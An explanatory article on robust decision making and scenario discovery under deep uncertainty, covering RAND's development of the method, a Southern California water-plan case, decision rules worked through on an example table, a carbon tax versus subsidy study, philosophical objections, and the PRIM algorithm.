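# Robust decision making and scenario discovery under deep uncertainty

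## Deep uncertainty and the search for ways a plan can fail

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing and improving plans when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, what the future will bring. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, developed it from the 1990s onward. Analysts take a proposed plan, run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then use those conditions to revise the plan. Agencies have used RDM for water supply, flood protection, energy and defence. It belongs to a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU).

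Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of how the forces at work produce an outcome, the probabilities to assign to the model's uncertain quantities, and how to value the possible outcomes. This definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). RAND's current introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps it almost unchanged.

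Ordinary risk does not have these problems. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) uses the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. Rain is an ordinary risk here because both diners know how it would affect the meal, a weather service estimates its probability, and both would rather stay dry. If avoiding a soaked evening is worth $100 and the chance of rain is 30 percent, the planner can multiply the two and conclude that a table under a roof is worth up to $30.

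Now suppose the dinner is a first date, and the planner hopes it will lead to a relationship. There is no reliable model of what makes one stranger like another over dinner, and no record from which to estimate the odds. The guest may also want something quite different from the evening, so the two of them would score the same outcome differently. Multiplying probabilities by values doesn't help, because all of those numbers are in doubt. The planner can still ask what would ruin the evening. For instance, the guest might be allergic to seafood, and the planner can find that out when inviting them.

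### Two orders of work

Most quantitative advice to governments follows an approach that RAND researchers call "predict then act". Analysts use the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then work out which plan does best if that estimate is right. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they are not, the parties tend either to argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or to trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

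In RDM, analysts reverse the usual order of analysis by starting with a plan and then looking for futures in which it would fail. A future is one complete set of values for the model's uncertain inputs. In slides on the method, Lempert calls this order "agree on decisions", a phrase he credits to a 2014 World Bank paper by Nidhi Kalra and others. People who expect different futures may still be able to agree on what to do.

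A dispute over terrorism insurance shows how much the order can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee to insurers against losses from very large attacks, and members wanted to know whether it would cost or save taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury needed a single figure for this, assumed it would be zero, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND's analysts varied the figure from zero to full compensation, along with 16 other inputs, and ran thousands of combinations. Whether the guarantee saved money depended mostly on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would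 have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation other than zero.

Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND, which developed the method, says its analysis played a significant part in the debate, but the vote alone is weak evidence of what influenced Congress. The case shows only that the agencies' answer rested on one assumption that many people found unrealistic, and that the usual order of work had hidden it. Reversing that order does not produce a single best answer, however, and someone must still choose the ranges to explore and decide what counts as failure.

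### From war games to a planning method

RDM grew out of a dispute about combat simulations. In the early 1980s, RAND worked intensively on computer models of military campaigns to inform decisions about weapons and strategy. Everyone knew the models were imperfect, but the staff disagreed about how much this mattered. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. They considered this a fair test because both sides' forces were public knowledge and the long voyage left time for analysis. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

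The researchers who later built RDM came to think that the sceptics should have judged the models by whether working with them could improve British decisions about which forces to bring and how to use them. Even if the British had known the exact odds of each outcome, they would not have known what to decide.

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, written for the US Army, RAND computer scientist Steven Bankes (1992) asked why some very large models succeed while others fail. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions worked very well even though they were enormous and used primitive programming tools, so neither size nor poor software could explain the failures. The builders of these successful models could check their predictions by experiment. Analysts cannot run repeated experiments to check a model of a world war, and the same is true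 of most systems that interest policymakers. Data are thin, theories compete, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results. Adding detail to a model of such a system makes it look more realistic but does not make it more valid.

Bankes set out the standard distinction between consolidative and exploratory models in RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). A consolidative model combines what people know about a system into a single package. Once experiments have validated it, people can use it in place of the real system to make predictions. An exploratory model is used to work out what follows from many different assumptions, without favoring any of them.

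A run of a validated model is a forecast, while a run of an exploratory model is an experiment that shows what follows from the model's assumptions. On its own, an exploratory run has no meaning for policy, but Bankes saw two legitimate uses for such runs. A conclusion that holds across all the plausible models is safe to draw even though nobody knows which model is right. A single plausible run can also be enough to refute a common-sense argument by showing a case in which it fails. Bankes conceded that no search could cover every plausible model, so the analyst gets an imperfect picture of the possibilities that improves with more runs.

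Other RAND researchers were meanwhile looking for the weak points of plans without using a computer model. The US Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by projecting trends, which lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, the report that preceded Dewar's book of the same name, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting instead with the assumptions beneath the existing plan, which the planners could know. The planners list those assumptions, pick out the ones whose failure would force a significant change of plan, and ask which of these some plausible event could overturn within the planning period.

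Dewar's book calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan depends on it. In a plan to take someone to a restaurant on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free that day is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if this is a first date, but fairly safe if it is a spouse's birthday. When an assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners using the method take shaping actions to make failure less likely, such as booking the table, and hedging actions to prepare for failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car. They also watch signposts, such as the forecast on Friday morning, for warnings of trouble.

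Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in 2000, appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised when this was pointed out, and the market turned before the company had thought through a downturn. Dewar admits, however, that nobody can directly count the surprises a planning method prevents. In their 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues went further and conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove such a method works. They settled for asking whether planners found it useful. This is a weak test, and RDM is just as hard to validate.

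Assumption-Based Planning also depends on people noticing their own assumptions, and people are poor at seeing how several modest changes might combine. A computer can try the combinations. In a 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues combined the two approaches and called the result robust decision making. They proposed considering hundreds to millions of cases, preferring plans that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures over plans that are best in one, and letting plans change as information arrives. People and computers would work through the cases interactively, with people suggesting plans and spotting patterns while computers kept track of long chains of cause and effect and searched "without prejudice" for counterexamples to what the people had come to believe.

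In *Shaping the Future* (Scientific American, 2005), three researchers retold for general readers their study of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Their model was deliberately simple, with 41 uncertain inputs. Continuing with present policy did well only if pollution per unit of output fell faster than the economy grew. A crash programme of regulation and investment removed the danger of catastrophe but could cost far more than necessary. A third plan, which set strict emission limits and relaxed them if the cost passed an agreed ceiling, did well in most futures. The researchers then searched for the futures in which it failed and found that these were the ones where innovation was extremely expensive.

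### The cycle, followed through one water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California where towns were rapidly replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan called for meeting growing demand by raising groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan, and Lempert and colleagues use the case to explain the method.

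Analysts and the parties to the decision begin an RDM study by framing the problem. They sort its elements into exogenous uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and measures (M), a framework called XLRM.

| Letter | Meaning | In the water plan |
|---|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | Factors outside the planners' control that may decide whether the plan succeeds | Future climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, whether the recycling and groundwater projects deliver |
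| L, levers | Actions the planners can take | The 2005 plan, plus possible additions such as more recycling or storing surplus water for dry years |
| R, relationships | How actions and uncertainties together produce results | A computer model of the region's water supply and demand |
| M, measures | The standards by which people judge results | The cost of carrying out the plan plus the cost of any shortages |

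The agency also had to define failure, and chose any case in which total cost was at least 20 percent above the best estimate on which the original plan was based.

The analysts then used the model to calculate what the 2005 plan would cost up to 2030 under each of 200 combinations of assumptions. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of them. That 60 percent is a share of the runs, and it would be a probability of failure only if the analysts had drawn the 200 cases in proportion to the real odds. Under deep uncertainty, either nobody knows those odds or the parties dispute them.

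The third step is scenario discovery, in which a rule-finding algorithm searches the runs for a short description of the conditions under which the plan fails. Of the six uncertain inputs, a combination of three accounted for the high costs: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the amount seeping into the region's aquifers fell by 3 percent or more, and climate change harmed imported supplies more than expected. The plan would be expensive if all three happened together, but should do reasonably well otherwise. The agency's managers could then debate these conditions instead of a chart of 200 points.

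The agency asked which remedies it needed at once and which could wait, which led to the last two steps, weighing trade-offs and revising the plan. RAND tested six alternatives. Some added projects immediately. Others were adaptive, meaning that the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and act if the gap had grown past a set threshold. Adding these reviews to the 2005 plan, without changing its near-term actions, cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. Adopting every proposed project at once removed almost all of them but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the reviews together with extra recycling and dry-year storage, which left 25 high-cost cases.

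The periodic reviews alone removed roughly 90 of the 95 high-cost cases that the chosen plan eliminated. This is encouraging because reviews cost little, but it assumes that the agency will carry them out and be able to act when the threshold is crossed. The trade-off was also rough, because the analysts lacked better cost data and could only rank the options by how difficult they seemed.

Planners can bring probabilities back at this stage in a form that is easier to handle, by asking only whether a chance is above a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a revision costs $10 million whatever happens and saves $50 million if the three dry conditions occur together. It pays for itself on average if the chance of those conditions is above 10/50, or one in five. A manager who puts the chance at 30 percent and another who puts it at 70 should both vote for the revision, because both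 estimates are above one in five.

The cycle can then begin again with the revised plan, and careful analysts try to disprove their own conclusions. An early RDM study of climate policy compared carbon taxes alone with a mix of taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 futures, and found the mix more robust. The researchers had examined only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs closely, so they used an algorithm to search the rest for plausible futures that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Such a search is a much better test than a few spot checks, but it cannot find dangers that the model leaves out.

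### When nobody can read the model

Robert Lempert, who has worked on RDM since its beginnings, has recently presented it as a different role for experts. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he argues that people need experts more than ever in a period of rapid change, because unaided intuition will fail them, but that the experts are sure to be surprised too. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that experts who respond with predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He would instead have them bring several models, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust plans with the people who must live with them. For climate policy, in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) wants decision-makers to manage uncertainty through the actions they choose, rather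 than relying on science to remove it first. RAND adds that the approach can restore trust in science and may open the way to "empowering uses of AI".

These are a proponent's hopes, but experiments can test whether people shown the results of an RDM study understand them better, trust them more or decide more wisely.

RDM is meant for models that nobody can validate, but the hopes for it also depend on somebody being able to read them. That was easy to take for granted when analysts built their own models. Bankes cared a great deal about being able to read models, and he wanted them small enough for their users to inspect. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which is useful for working out the details of an argument but gives nobody a reason to believe it. He called it "superstitious behavior" to persuade people with the outputs of a "black box", and he complained that outsiders to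 the big simulations had to take the word of a "priesthood" who knew what was inside.

If an AI system writes the model and nobody reads the code, not even specialists understand how it works. A manager at the water agency who doubted the 3 percent threshold for the aquifers could have asked RAND's analysts where it came from and looked at the equations with them. Without analysts to ask, the manager cannot tell whether the threshold reflects the region's geology or an error in the code. Running the model 200 times with different inputs tests the plan against the assumptions, but it does not test the model, because every run uses the same equations.

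However, RDM does not require anyone to believe that the model is right. It produces a short statement about rain, aquifers and imported water, which people who know the region can dispute without reading any code. The empirical question is whether such statements give people who cannot inspect a model something they can check, or only make an unchecked model more persuasive.

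## Formal theory: choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

The water agency's comparison was easy because its revised plan had far fewer high-cost cases than the original. The managers only had to decide how much extra work they could take on. Most choices are harder. One plan might do very well if the rains come and badly if they don't, while another is mediocre either way, and nobody can agree on how likely the rains are. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such choices since the middle of the twentieth century, and RDM borrows from them.

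### The rules and what they choose

Every rule starts from a table with a row for each plan and a column for each future. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how good the outcome of that plan in that future would be for the person deciding. In the formulas below, u(i, j) is the utility of plan i in future j.

If people agree on p(j), the probability of each future j, the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. For each plan, they multiply its utility in each future by that future's probability and add up the products, then choose the plan with the largest total. The other rules do not use p(j).

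| Rule | Score for plan i | Choose the plan with |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The sum over all futures of p(j) × u(i, j) | the highest score |
| Wald | The lowest u(i, j) in any future | the highest score |
| Savage | The largest value of best(j) − u(i, j), where best(j) is the highest utility any plan reaches in future j | the lowest score |
| Hurwicz | α × the highest u(i, j) + (1 − α) × the lowest u(i, j), with α between 0 and 1 | the highest score |
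| Laplace | The sum of u(i, j) over all futures ÷ the number of futures | the highest score |
| Domain criterion, in the form RDM mostly uses | The number of futures in which u(i, j) is at least a threshold t | the highest score |

Abraham Wald's rule ranks plans by their worst outcomes. Leonard Savage's rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a future and the best that any available plan achieves there. It suits someone who will have to answer for the decision afterwards. Leonid Hurwicz's rule ranks plans by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes. The weight on the best outcome, α, is 1 for someone who looks only at best cases and 0 for someone who follows Wald. Laplace's rule treats all futures as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. The domain criterion, which Martin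 Starr proposed in a rather different form in the 1960s, counts the futures in which a plan is good enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three water plans would produce these benefits:

| Plan | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 20 |

The best results available in the three futures are 100, 70 and 45. Plan C falls short of them by 25, 0 and 25, so its largest regret is 25. Working through the other rules in the same way gives these scores:

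| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (worst outcome) | 10 | 45 | 20 | B |
| Savage (largest regret) | 35 | 40 | 25 | C |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.8 | 82 | 57 | 64 | A |
| Laplace (average) | 50 | 51.7 | 55 | C |
| Domain criterion, threshold 45 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Domain criterion, threshold 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |

Each plan is best under at least one rule. Expected utility doesn't identify a single best plan either, because someone who gives the wet, middling and dry futures probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent should choose A, while someone who gives them 20, 30 and 50 percent should choose B.

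The rules disagree because each one ignores different information. Wald's rule would still pick B if plan A had a payoff of a million in the wet future. Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between a plan's best and worst outcomes, so C, whose main strength is its 70 in the middling future, doesn't win at any value of α. B wins when α is below about 0.47, and A wins when it is higher.

Laplace's rule depends on how the analysts divide up the futures. If they split the dry future into "dry early" and "dry late", with the same benefits in both, the averages over four columns become 40, 50 and 46.25. The choice moves from C to B, although nothing about the plans or the climate has changed.

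Savage's rule is sensitive to the list of plans. Suppose we add a plan D that yields 90 in the dry future and nothing in the other two. D's largest regret is 100, and none of the rules above would choose it. But adding D raises the best available result in the dry future from 45 to 90, so C's regret there rises from 25 to 70 and A's from 35 to 80. B's largest regret is now 45, the smallest of the four, so the choice moves from C to B.

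RDM analysts mostly use the domain criterion because it comes closest to their aim of doing reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Unlike Wald's rule, it doesn't let a single terrible future decide the choice. It does need a threshold, and the worked table shows how much the result can depend on it. Analysts can also define "good enough" by regret, but then adding plan D can again change the result. If a plan passes whenever it comes within 30 of the best, C passes in all three futures before D is added but fails in the dry one afterward. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that changing the list of plans can redefine failure in this way.

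RDM analysts treat the choice of rule as part of framing the problem, which the parties discuss at the start. This is sensible because no rule is best everywhere, and simulation studies show that robustness measures give conflicting results in realistic models too. "Robust" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone names the measure. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that combine climate and economy, applies the phrase "robust decision-making" to Wald's and Savage's rules. Cai considers Wald's rule often too conservative, and describes economists using Savage's to choose carbon policies and to plan research spending on farm productivity. Those economists want the calculation to produce a single answer, which RDM analysts usually do not.

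### A carbon tax, a subsidy, or both

Many governments subsidise clean technology, and voters tend to like these subsidies. Standard economics recommends a carbon tax instead, because it treats a subsidy as wasteful unless a market failure is holding back a technology that would benefit everyone. Robalino and Lempert (2000) applied these ideas to the dispute in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, which examined when a government should add a subsidy to the tax.

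Two instruments allow four plans: neither, the tax alone, the subsidy alone, and both. The original paper compares the last three. RAND's later accounts add doing nothing, and report that this plan and the subsidy alone did consistently worse than the tax alone and the combination.

Both instruments were adaptive. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year, but it could not exceed the estimated damage from emissions, and it dropped back to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The researchers included that last condition because politicians would probably not keep raising a tax in a recession. The subsidy covered 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once the technology held half the market, or if the technology had not reached a fifth of the market after 15 years.

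To compare the plans, Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model, a simulation of many decision-makers who influence one another. Each agent was a producer that needed energy and chose among three kinds of technology: high-emission (such as coal), medium-emission (such as gas) and low-emission (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). Low-emission energy started at $19 per gigajoule, compared with $9 for high-emission energy and $8 for medium-emission energy. The agents had different priorities, disliked uncertainty to different degrees, and didn't know how well a new technology would work for them.

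Two feedbacks could help the clean technology catch on. Its cost fell as more agents used it, following C(t) = C(0) × N(t)^(−β), where N is the number of units adopted so far and β sets how fast costs fall. With β at 0.2, a tenfold rise in N cuts the cost by about 37 percent. Agents also learned how well a technology performed by asking a random sample of others who had tried it. An early adopter therefore makes the technology cheaper and better understood for everyone else, but gets nothing in return. A subsidy can pay early adopters for this benefit, whereas a tax raises costs for all producers, whether they are keen or reluctant to adopt.

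The model had more than 40 parameters. Published estimates fixed some of them, but for many the researchers had only a wide range. They used a search algorithm to find combinations of values consistent with what was known. The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1 percent to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. The search produced the study's 1,611 futures, in which emissions in 2045 ranged from 3.4 billion to 91.5 billion tons of carbon and the market share of low-emission technologies ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

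A model whose answers vary more than tenfold is useless for forecasting emissions, but it can still help compare plans, because the researchers could run each plan under the same assumptions and look at the difference. They measured regret in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045. They averaged each figure over repeated runs, because the same inputs could lead to different results depending on which agents happened to consult each other.

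They varied five inputs closely and held the rest at their average values. Four of these governed the spread of clean technology: how fast its cost fell with use, how many others each agent consulted, how much agents disliked risk, and how much their preferences differed. The fifth was the damage from climate change.

The tax alone had the lower regret when the agents were similar, costs hardly fell with use and little learning took place. Robalino and Lempert call this the "classical" case because it matches the assumptions behind the standard advice. Once these effects became appreciable, the combined plan did better. Differences among the agents mattered because they created a group of willing early adopters whom the subsidy could reach. The combined plan also gained when agents were either very risk-averse or hardly risk-averse at all, while the tax did relatively well in between.

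The combined plan also had only a small regret in futures where the tax alone was better, while the tax alone could have a large regret where the combined plan was better. This is the main reason the researchers called the combined plan robust, and it is robust by both the domain criterion and Savage's rule. The combined plan also made economic output less variable in the futures where it did better.

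They then calculated that someone would have to give the non-classical futures about one chance in three before preferring the combined plan. The exact figure depended on how likely that person thought serious climate damage was. If agents were varied and cautious, the combined plan could be worthwhile even with β at about 0.1, one sixth of the value other researchers had estimated for gas turbines.

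The final search for counterexamples covered roughly 5,000 further points. RAND's later accounts say that it found none, but the original paper reports additional cases in which the tax alone did better: where agents learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, the results varied so much from run to run that the researchers could not tell which plan did better. Most of these exceptions fit the pattern the researchers had already described, so the conclusion still holds.

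There are better reasons for caution. Robalino and Lempert admit that random sampling is almost certainly a poor model of how businesses learn from each other, and that they could not calibrate the learning parameters to real data. The combined plan did less well in an earlier version of the model, in which damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the amount accumulated in the air. The choice of measure also matters, because world output varied only from about $86 trillion to $95 trillion across the 1,611 futures while emissions varied enormously. Two plans could therefore have similar regrets and still lead to very different climates.

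Later work gives the conclusion some support. Cai describes a 2020 model, built with two co-authors, in which a carbon tax combined with a renewable energy subsidy was the best possible policy and either instrument alone was second best. However, that model also assumes that clean technology gets cheaper with use, an assumption on which much of the earlier study's result depends. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which subsidies alone were a workable response to climate change, whereas in the 2020 model subsidies alone were more efficient than a tax alone when the climate target was mild.

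### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists would say that none of this is necessary. Bayesians hold that a rational person can express any uncertainty as probabilities, even if only as rough personal judgements, and should then maximise expected utility. The philosopher John Broome's advice for climate policy is to "do your best with probabilities and values". In *Tough enough?* (2022), the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether RDM researchers have a good reason to do anything else.

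According to the RDM literature, evidence about the distant future usually fits many different sets of probabilities. A plan that is best under the set someone favours may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that are just as defensible. Optimising for one set and ignoring the rest therefore seems reckless.

RDM analysts decline to assign probabilities to futures, but they seem to assign equal ones implicitly when they call a plan robust because it succeeds in most futures. That judgment requires counting futures, and counting gives each one the same weight. The domain criterion is Laplace's rule applied to a simpler set of scores. With a threshold of 60, each outcome in the worked table scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so Plan C averages two thirds, and Plans A and B average one third each. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who introduced a similar measure of robustness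 in 1972, acknowledged that it was equivalent to Laplace's rule with scores of this kind.

This affects the numbers that analysts report. Suppose a plan fails whenever demand grows by more than 2 percent a year. If the analysts spread their runs evenly between 0 and 4 percent, the plan fails in half of them. If they extend the range to 8 percent to be safe, it fails in three quarters, although the plan and the evidence are the same. The carbon study also uses equal weights. For the chart behind the one-in-three figure, Robalino and Lempert combined the four technology inputs into an index with six levels. They varied the probability of the classical level and divided the rest equally among the other five. A different division could have changed the figure.

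One reply is to work with a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures. Each distribution is one defensible opinion about how likely the futures are, and Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set to a committee. Theorists have proposed several rules for such a committee. A permissive rule allows any plan that is best in at least one member's opinion, and in the carbon study it would probably allow the tax, the subsidy or both. A strict rule allows only a plan that is best in every member's opinion, and would probably allow none of them. A third rule takes each plan's expected utility according to the member most pessimistic about it, and chooses the plan for which this figure is highest.

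A robust plan ought to be one that most of the committee can accept. Starr's original rule applies this idea. It considers every assignment of probabilities to the futures and picks the plan with the highest expected utility under the largest share of them. In the worked table, C comes first under 39.6 percent of the assignments, B under 31.6 percent and A under 28.8 percent.

But "most" again requires someone to weigh the members, and Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory who also proposed the regret rule, argued that this reduces to ordinary probability. Suppose a manager thinks the right probability of a dry future is either 20 percent or 60 percent and considers the two equally likely to be right. The manager's overall probability of a dry future is then (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6), or 40 percent, and a Bayesian can maximise expected utility with that single figure.

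Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one member of the committee is right. If the evidence is so thin that no exact probability is correct, then no member is right, and the weight given to each is not the probability that it is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and note that RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct set exists.

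This defence does not cover the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will come true. The philosophers find that practice harder to defend against the charge that it brings in probabilities "via the back door", and they seem to be right. For instance, a reader can use the water plan's 60 percent failure rate to guide a decision only if they accept that the analysts' 200 cases weight the possible futures fairly.

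RDM analysts can avoid much of the problem if they report the conditions under which a plan fails, or show which beliefs favour which plan and let people locate their own beliefs, instead of counting. Robalino and Lempert say that their method is compatible with ordinary probability analysis, since anyone who has a distribution can apply it to the same runs. A Bayesian should accept this. The remaining dispute is about what a group should do when its members place themselves at different points on the same chart. Broome's advice covers how each member should choose, but not whose probabilities the group should use.

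The philosophers also ask why RDM researchers look for plans that are good enough on many distributions, whereas Starr looked for plans that are best on many. Their answer comes from voting theory. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of tax and subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix and each voter can choose only one option, the majority may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent. This is less likely if people may vote for every option they find acceptable.

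Starr's rule has the same weakness as the one-choice ballot. In the worked table, a near-copy of plan C could take half of C's 39.6 percent and leave B the winner. Counting the distributions on which a plan is good enough avoids this, as long as the standard is fixed. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against setting the standard by regret. Plan D shows one reason why, since it changed which plans came close enough to the best without being a serious option itself.

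### Where the table comes from

All of these arguments begin with a finished table, with plans as rows and futures as columns. Helgeson argues that philosophers have overlooked what RDM and similar methods contribute because they expect a rule for choosing among the rows, while most of the work in these methods goes into deciding what the rows and columns should be. Decision theory offers little guidance on how to develop plans or which differences between futures need separate columns. In Helgeson's view, the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in these early steps.

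Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply by Casey Brown and colleagues. Brown's team began with the existing reservoirs and a standard of a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would make the system miss that standard. This divided all possible climates into two groups, which Helgeson labels "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then have to judge only how likely a "too dry" climate is, which is much easier than assigning probabilities to every detail of the future climate.

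With the simpler table, the people deciding accept a vaguer description of the consequences in exchange for a more believable judgement about the climate. "Too dry" covers both a system that meets demand with 90 percent reliability and one that meets it with 30 percent, and they may care a great deal about the difference.

Helgeson's account answers part of the Bayesian objection, because if RDM is mainly a way of building the table, a Bayesian can add probabilities to the finished table and choose by expected utility. RDM's developers have sometimes described it this way. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" and instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. But Lempert had also written, in 2002, that robustness and satisficing (settling for a good enough result) are particularly suitable standards under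 deep uncertainty, which is advice about how to choose. Mogensen and Thorstad read it as such, and add that any tool for framing decisions must assume something about what a good decision is, because otherwise there would be no basis for selecting which information to emphasise.

One of Helgeson's own examples supports them. Julianne Quinn and colleagues searched for ways to operate four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where each set of operating rules involved 176 numbers. They scored the candidates on hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi, and kept those that no other candidate beat on all three. Although this step only produced a shortlist, in one version of the study it already applied a slightly softened form of Wald's rule, because each score was a candidate's tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulated trials. Most of the options had therefore been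 removed before anyone began to deliberate. The team found that even subtle changes in how they set up the problem could produce significantly different shortlists.

The choice of a starting plan can have a similar effect. Suppose that analysts define failure in the worked table as any benefit below 45. If they start from plan A, they will report that it fails unless the future is wet. If they start from C, they will report failure only in the dry future, and if they start from B, they will report none. All three reports are accurate, but they divide the same three futures differently. A decision theorist would normally object to giving one plan this special position. The usual defence is that RDM analysts repeat the exercise with other plans, so that people see the problem from several sides. This defence holds only when the analysts have the time and money to do so.

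## How scenario discovery works

Analysts used scenario discovery to summarize 200 runs of the Inland Empire water model in one sentence about rainfall, aquifers and imported water. RAND researchers developed the technique in the 2000s, and *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) gave it its standard form.

The search uses only the inputs and result of each run, so analysts can apply it to any simulation, even one whose equations they cannot inspect.

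### Making the table of runs

Analysts first choose a range for each uncertain input and decide which combinations of values to run. They can rarely run them all, since nine inputs with only three values each give 19,683 combinations. A common solution is Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 runs, analysts divide each input's range into 1,000 equal intervals, draw one value from each interval, and combine the values of different inputs at random. This spreads the runs evenly along each input's range, whereas a regular grid of about 1,000 runs could include only two values of each of the nine inputs. The sample still covers combinations of inputs thinly.

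The analysts then run the model on every combination, keeping the plan fixed, and label each run a success or a failure. Someone has to choose the threshold for failure, as with the domain criterion. In CEVE 421/521's *Lab 8*, a university exercise about flood protection, students count a plan as failing in any run where it costs more than 672 million euros, the cost of one reasonable plan under typical conditions. A lower limit would turn more runs into failures, which might change the conditions the search finds.

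### Peeling and pasting

Most analysts search the table with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The aim is to find a box, meaning a set of ranges on a few inputs, in which failures are unusually common. The procedure has five steps:

1. Begin with a box that holds every run.
2. List the thin slices that could come off it. Each numerical input offers two, one at the top of its range and one at the bottom, so nine inputs offer 18.
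3. Work out what share of the remaining runs would be failures after removing each slice, and remove the slice that leaves the highest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller box until it reaches a minimum size.
5. Try pasting thin slices back onto each side, and keep any that raise the share of failures further.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail and each slice holds 5 percent of the runs in the box. If the 50 runs with the lowest demand include no failures, removing them leaves 200 failures among 950 runs, which raises the share of failures from 20 to 21.1 percent. If the 50 runs with the highest rainfall include four failures, removing them leaves 196 failures among 950 runs, or 20.6 percent. Of these two slices, PRIM would remove the low-demand one.

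The most widely used version of PRIM is part of the EMA Workbench, a free software package by Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology. According to its manual page, EMA Workbench's *prim*, each slice by default removes 5 percent of the runs still in the box, and the smallest allowed box holds 5 percent of all runs. These thin slices make the method "patient". Shrinking the box to a tenth of the runs takes about 45 cuts, compared with four if each cut halved the box, so one poor cut does little damage. Pasting can repair some of that damage, because a limit that helped early on may be tighter than necessary once other inputs have limits too.

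PRIM can cut a categorical input only by removing a whole category, which may hold a third of the runs. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) illustrates the problem with 110 runs, 30 of them failures, and two inputs, one numerical and one with three categories. The rule in step 3 removes an entire category and loses five failures with it. If analysts instead divide each slice's gain by the number of runs it removes, PRIM takes a thin slice from the numerical input. The EMA Workbench now uses the second rule by default. When every input is numerical, the two rules give almost identical results.

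### Coverage, density and simplicity

Analysts judge a box by two fractions:

- **Coverage** = failing runs inside the box ÷ all failing runs
- **Density** = failing runs inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose that after many cuts the box in the invented example holds 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75 percent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 percent. The box misses 50 failures and includes 30 successes.

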